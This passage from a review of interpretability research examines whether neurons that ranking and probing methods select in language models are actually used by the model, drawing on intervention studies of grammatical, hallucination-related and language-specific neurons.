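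Eswar and colleagues also compared the lists each method produced from different amounts of text, which the 2023 study did not do. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP's list from eight text samples had an overlap score of 0.635 with its list from 128 samples, and integrated gradients scored 0.756. LRP's two lists overlapped about as much as the lists from different attribution methods did. A ranking based on average activation scored 0.934 on this check, yet it was among the worst at identifying rows that the model could work without.

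## Does the model use the neurons that the methods select?

A neuron can carry information about a concept without the model using that information. Suppose a neuron's activation is high on plural nouns, but the later layers don't use it. All six methods could rank this neuron first, even though changing its activation would not affect the model's predictions. Fan and colleagues ran no interventions, so their scores don't show whether the model uses the neurons that the methods select.

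Such neurons could well exist, because the information a model encodes often differs from the information it uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises, a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a property matters to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar result for human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object.

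*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that show the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

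Antverg and Belinkov compared Probeless, Gaussian and a version of LCA in multilingual BERT. They used 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, covering nine languages and attributes such as tense, number and gender. They tested each method's ranking of neurons with a linear and a Gaussian classifier, and added reversed and random rankings for comparison.

In almost half of the combinations, the methods' rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. The Gaussian classifier sometimes did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear classifier did with LCA's top neurons. In other cases the Gaussian classifier failed, and the linear classifier did better than it even when using a random or reversed ranking.

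High accuracy can therefore reflect a good classifier rather than a good ranking. The Gaussian classifier also memorised more, as its results on randomly assigned labels showed. When the Gaussian and LCA rankings were tested with the same classifier, Gaussian's was better for small sets of neurons and LCA's for large ones. Probeless usually did worse than both.

### Shifting the activations

The order changed when Antverg and Belinkov intervened on the model. They altered the top-ranked neurons in one layer, let the later layers run as usual and checked which word the model predicted. An intervention on tense succeeded if it changed "makes" to "made", which has the same lemma (dictionary form) but a different tense. A change to "prepared" did not count as a success because it also changed the lemma.

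They tried setting the neurons to zero and shifting them towards the other label:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the other label − mean for the current label)

The multiplier α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and decreased down the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons changed the gender but kept the lemma in 37% of predictions, and the total error rate was 49%. Setting the same neurons to zero produced rates of 0% and 1%, respectively.

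Zeroing neurons generally had little effect. In layer 2, even zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons usually left the output unchanged. One likely reason is that a value of zero does not represent the other gender, while the untouched neurons still encode the original one. An unchanged output after zeroing a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the neuron.

The next table gives the results for English tense. Each cell shows how often the tense changed while the lemma stayed the same, and how many neurons had been shifted when shifting more stopped helping.

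| Layer | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39%, 60 neurons | 26%, 150 neurons | 38%, 30 neurons |
| 7 | 37%, 50 neurons | 34%, 70 neurons | 34%, 30 neurons |
| 12 | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |

LCA does slightly better here, but Probeless comes close with about half as many neurons. English tense is also one of Probeless's weaker cases. Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer that Antverg and Belinkov report for this test.

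This is evidence for Probeless that, unlike the 2023 vote, does not depend on which neurons other methods choose. Gaussian did worst in both studies, despite its good results with probes. However, Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless also tends to select neurons that the model uses for other attributes. In the Spanish example, 12% of predictions went wrong in some other way.

The intervention also favours Probeless. It shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference in means, which is what Probeless ranks by, so Probeless's neurons get the largest shifts. These shifts can push activations far outside their normal range. If a neuron averages 0.2 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones, a multiplier of 8 takes it from 0.2 to 2.6. The result shows that later layers respond to these neurons, but not how much those layers depend on them at ordinary activations.

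In XLM-R, Probeless had the highest success rate in only 11 of the 24 combinations, LCA in eight, and they tied in five. Yet XLM-R is one of the models where Probeless led most clearly in the 2023 vote. So the method that agrees most with the others is not always the best at finding neurons that the model uses.

### Explanations that fit the activations

Some researchers start from a neuron and look for a concept that describes it. Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-rated explanations. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday"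 in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the units as the explanations implied. For a unit that supposedly represented years, they could give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace the unit's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the unit represented the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt. They found little to no causal effect across the explanations they tested.

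The original ratings were high partly because of how Bills and colleagues chose the text. They used ten excerpts per unit, five of which contained its strongest activations, so the excerpts rarely included cases where the concept was present but the unit stayed inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that scores based on this kind of sampling cannot detect explanations that are too broad.

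They checked 18 scores by removing half of a concept's labels at random, and separately by adding as many false labels as there were true ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five consistently did, including intersection over union, on which the IoU method is based. The difference in mean activation, which Probeless uses, often did not fall when labels were removed.

When a concept is rare, missing labels can lower intersection over union much more than the difference in means. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 100 words with the concept and 0 on 99,900 others. With all the labels, both scores are 1. If 50 of the 100 words lack the label, the difference in means is 1 − 50/99,950, or about 0.9995, while intersection over union drops to 0.5.

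This matters less for Probeless than it may seem, because Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well a score identifies the right concept for a given neuron, whereas Probeless ranks neurons for a given concept. Their two checks also concern only which inputs activate a neuron, so a score can pass both even if the model never uses the neuron.

The sample of inputs matters too. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a score from a sample may be from its true value. For intersection over union, the limit depends on n, the number of inputs that have the concept, activate the neuron or both. With 95% probability, the error is at most

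√(log(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

With 200 such inputs, this is about 0.10, which could easily change the order of neurons with similar scores.

Yan and colleagues also proposed resampling the inputs many times and reporting a set of likely concepts for a neuron instead of one. They proved a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. Their experiments used vision models and did not test whether the networks relied on the neurons.

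### Hallucination neurons

A set of neurons can predict and affect a behaviour without being the only set that does. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier claim that a few feed-forward units detect and control hallucination. They used Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, which each have 348,160 such units.

They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. They then trained a probe with the Lasso (L1) penalty to distinguish the two groups, and selected the units with nonzero weights, of which there were between two and ten. In Gemma, the probe scored 0.811 on trivia questions from TriviaQA, 0.974 on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and only 0.628 on web questions from NQ-Open. Guessing scores 0.5.

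When Cavus and colleagues suppressed the selected units in Gemma, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the 2.4-point drop may not depend on which units they suppressed. They treat the drop as evidence that the selected units have a causal effect beyond that of random units, but their significance test compares suppression only with the unmodified model.

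The direction of the effect is also surprising, because suppressing these units should have raised accuracy if they caused hallucinations. In MedGemma, suppression instead lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 0.9 points, and doubling the activations lowered it by 1.9. One possible reason is that the probe selects any unit with a nonzero weight, including those that indicate a correct answer.

Three further checks on Gemma show that the selection was not unique:

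| Questions | Units selected | Units with a close correlate | Overlap score after resampling | Selected units also found with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected units, 19 had a close correlate, meaning an unselected unit whose correlation with the selected one was above 0.7 or below −0.7. With so many correlated units, a small overlap between the Lasso and Ridge (L2) lists is expected. The selection also depended on the sample of questions, since the resampling scores correspond to lists that share about 62 to 82% of their units.

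To see how the findings fit together, suppose ten units carry nearly the same signal and the model adds their signals together. Any three of them predict the behaviour well, and suppressing any three weakens the total signal by about 30%, which changes some of the answers. All 120 possible sets of three would therefore pass both tests. An intervention shows that the chosen set has an effect, but not that other sets lack one.

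The results across datasets support this view. The probe trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, although the units selected for the two datasets had none in common.

Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two closely related models and that the effects were small. They also did not suppress units one at a time or check whether suppression damaged the models' general abilities. Such damage could explain the drop in accuracy.

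### Neurons that can replace each other

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether causal neuron circuits are unique by intervening on all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected feed-forward units. The questions required two steps. In one question, the model had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba, then get from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the units' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba", which could make the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

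Replacing all 12 units changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 combinations of question and model, while replacing 12 random units never did. Replacing a few of the 12 was often enough, and sometimes replacing just one was. For 17 of the 28 combinations, replacing either of two subsets that shared no units could change the preferred answer. Two methods that select entirely different units could therefore both have found units that affect the answer.

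Yavuz's other experiment shows that zeroing can mislead in the opposite direction from Antverg and Belinkov's experiment. Zeroing 12 units in a small model reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But the 12 units had nearly the same activations for every question, and replacing those activations with ones from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model needed the units to be active, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

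Redundancy also varies between behaviours. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of feed-forward units that affect its predictions. One group of six makes the model predict words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction, but removing several disrupted it. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular unit was enough to disrupt the copying.

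Shilov and colleagues also found a group of nine units that detects the plural ending -s. Without this group, the model treats the preceding word as singular. The nine units are spread over seven layers, so a method that ranks units one layer at a time, as in the 2023 study, could not find the whole group in a single ranking.

### Do neurons found by several methods matter more?

Fan and colleagues assumed that neurons chosen by many methods are more informative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) partly tests this assumption on neurons specific to one language. An older method, LAPE, measures how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language. The paper's new method compares the full distribution of activations, including negative ones.

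In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods shared 989 neurons, an overlap score of only 0.15. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much this increased the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia text.

| Neurons found by | Number | Increase for the target language | Increase for other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
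| New method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

The shared neurons had the most selective effect, which supports the assumption. But keeping only these would have discarded 1,983 neurons whose total effect on the target language was slightly larger. In the second model, SmolLM3-3B, the neurons found only by the new method had about as much effect per neuron as the shared ones, so a neuron that one method misses can still have a large effect.

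The study also included a control that Antverg and Belinkov's test lacked, which was to shift random neurons by the same number of standard deviations. This had about 1% of the effect, so the size of the shift does not explain the result.

Researchers can also use interventions to compare scoring methods without a vote. Shilov and colleagues used eight scores to find groups of units, then counted the prompts on which a group passed their causal tests in at least one layer. The best score multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to that unit. Groups found with this score passed on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 6.3 to 9.0% for the other four scores that used gradients. For the three scores based only on activations, the figure was 2.5 to 2.7%, no better than the 2.9% for groups with shuffled members.

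Those three scores measure how active a unit is on a single prompt, while Probeless and the IoU method compare words with and without a concept, so the result does not show that either would fail the same test. But none of the six methods in the 2023 evaluation uses the model's output to score neurons, so none directly measures a neuron's effect on that output.
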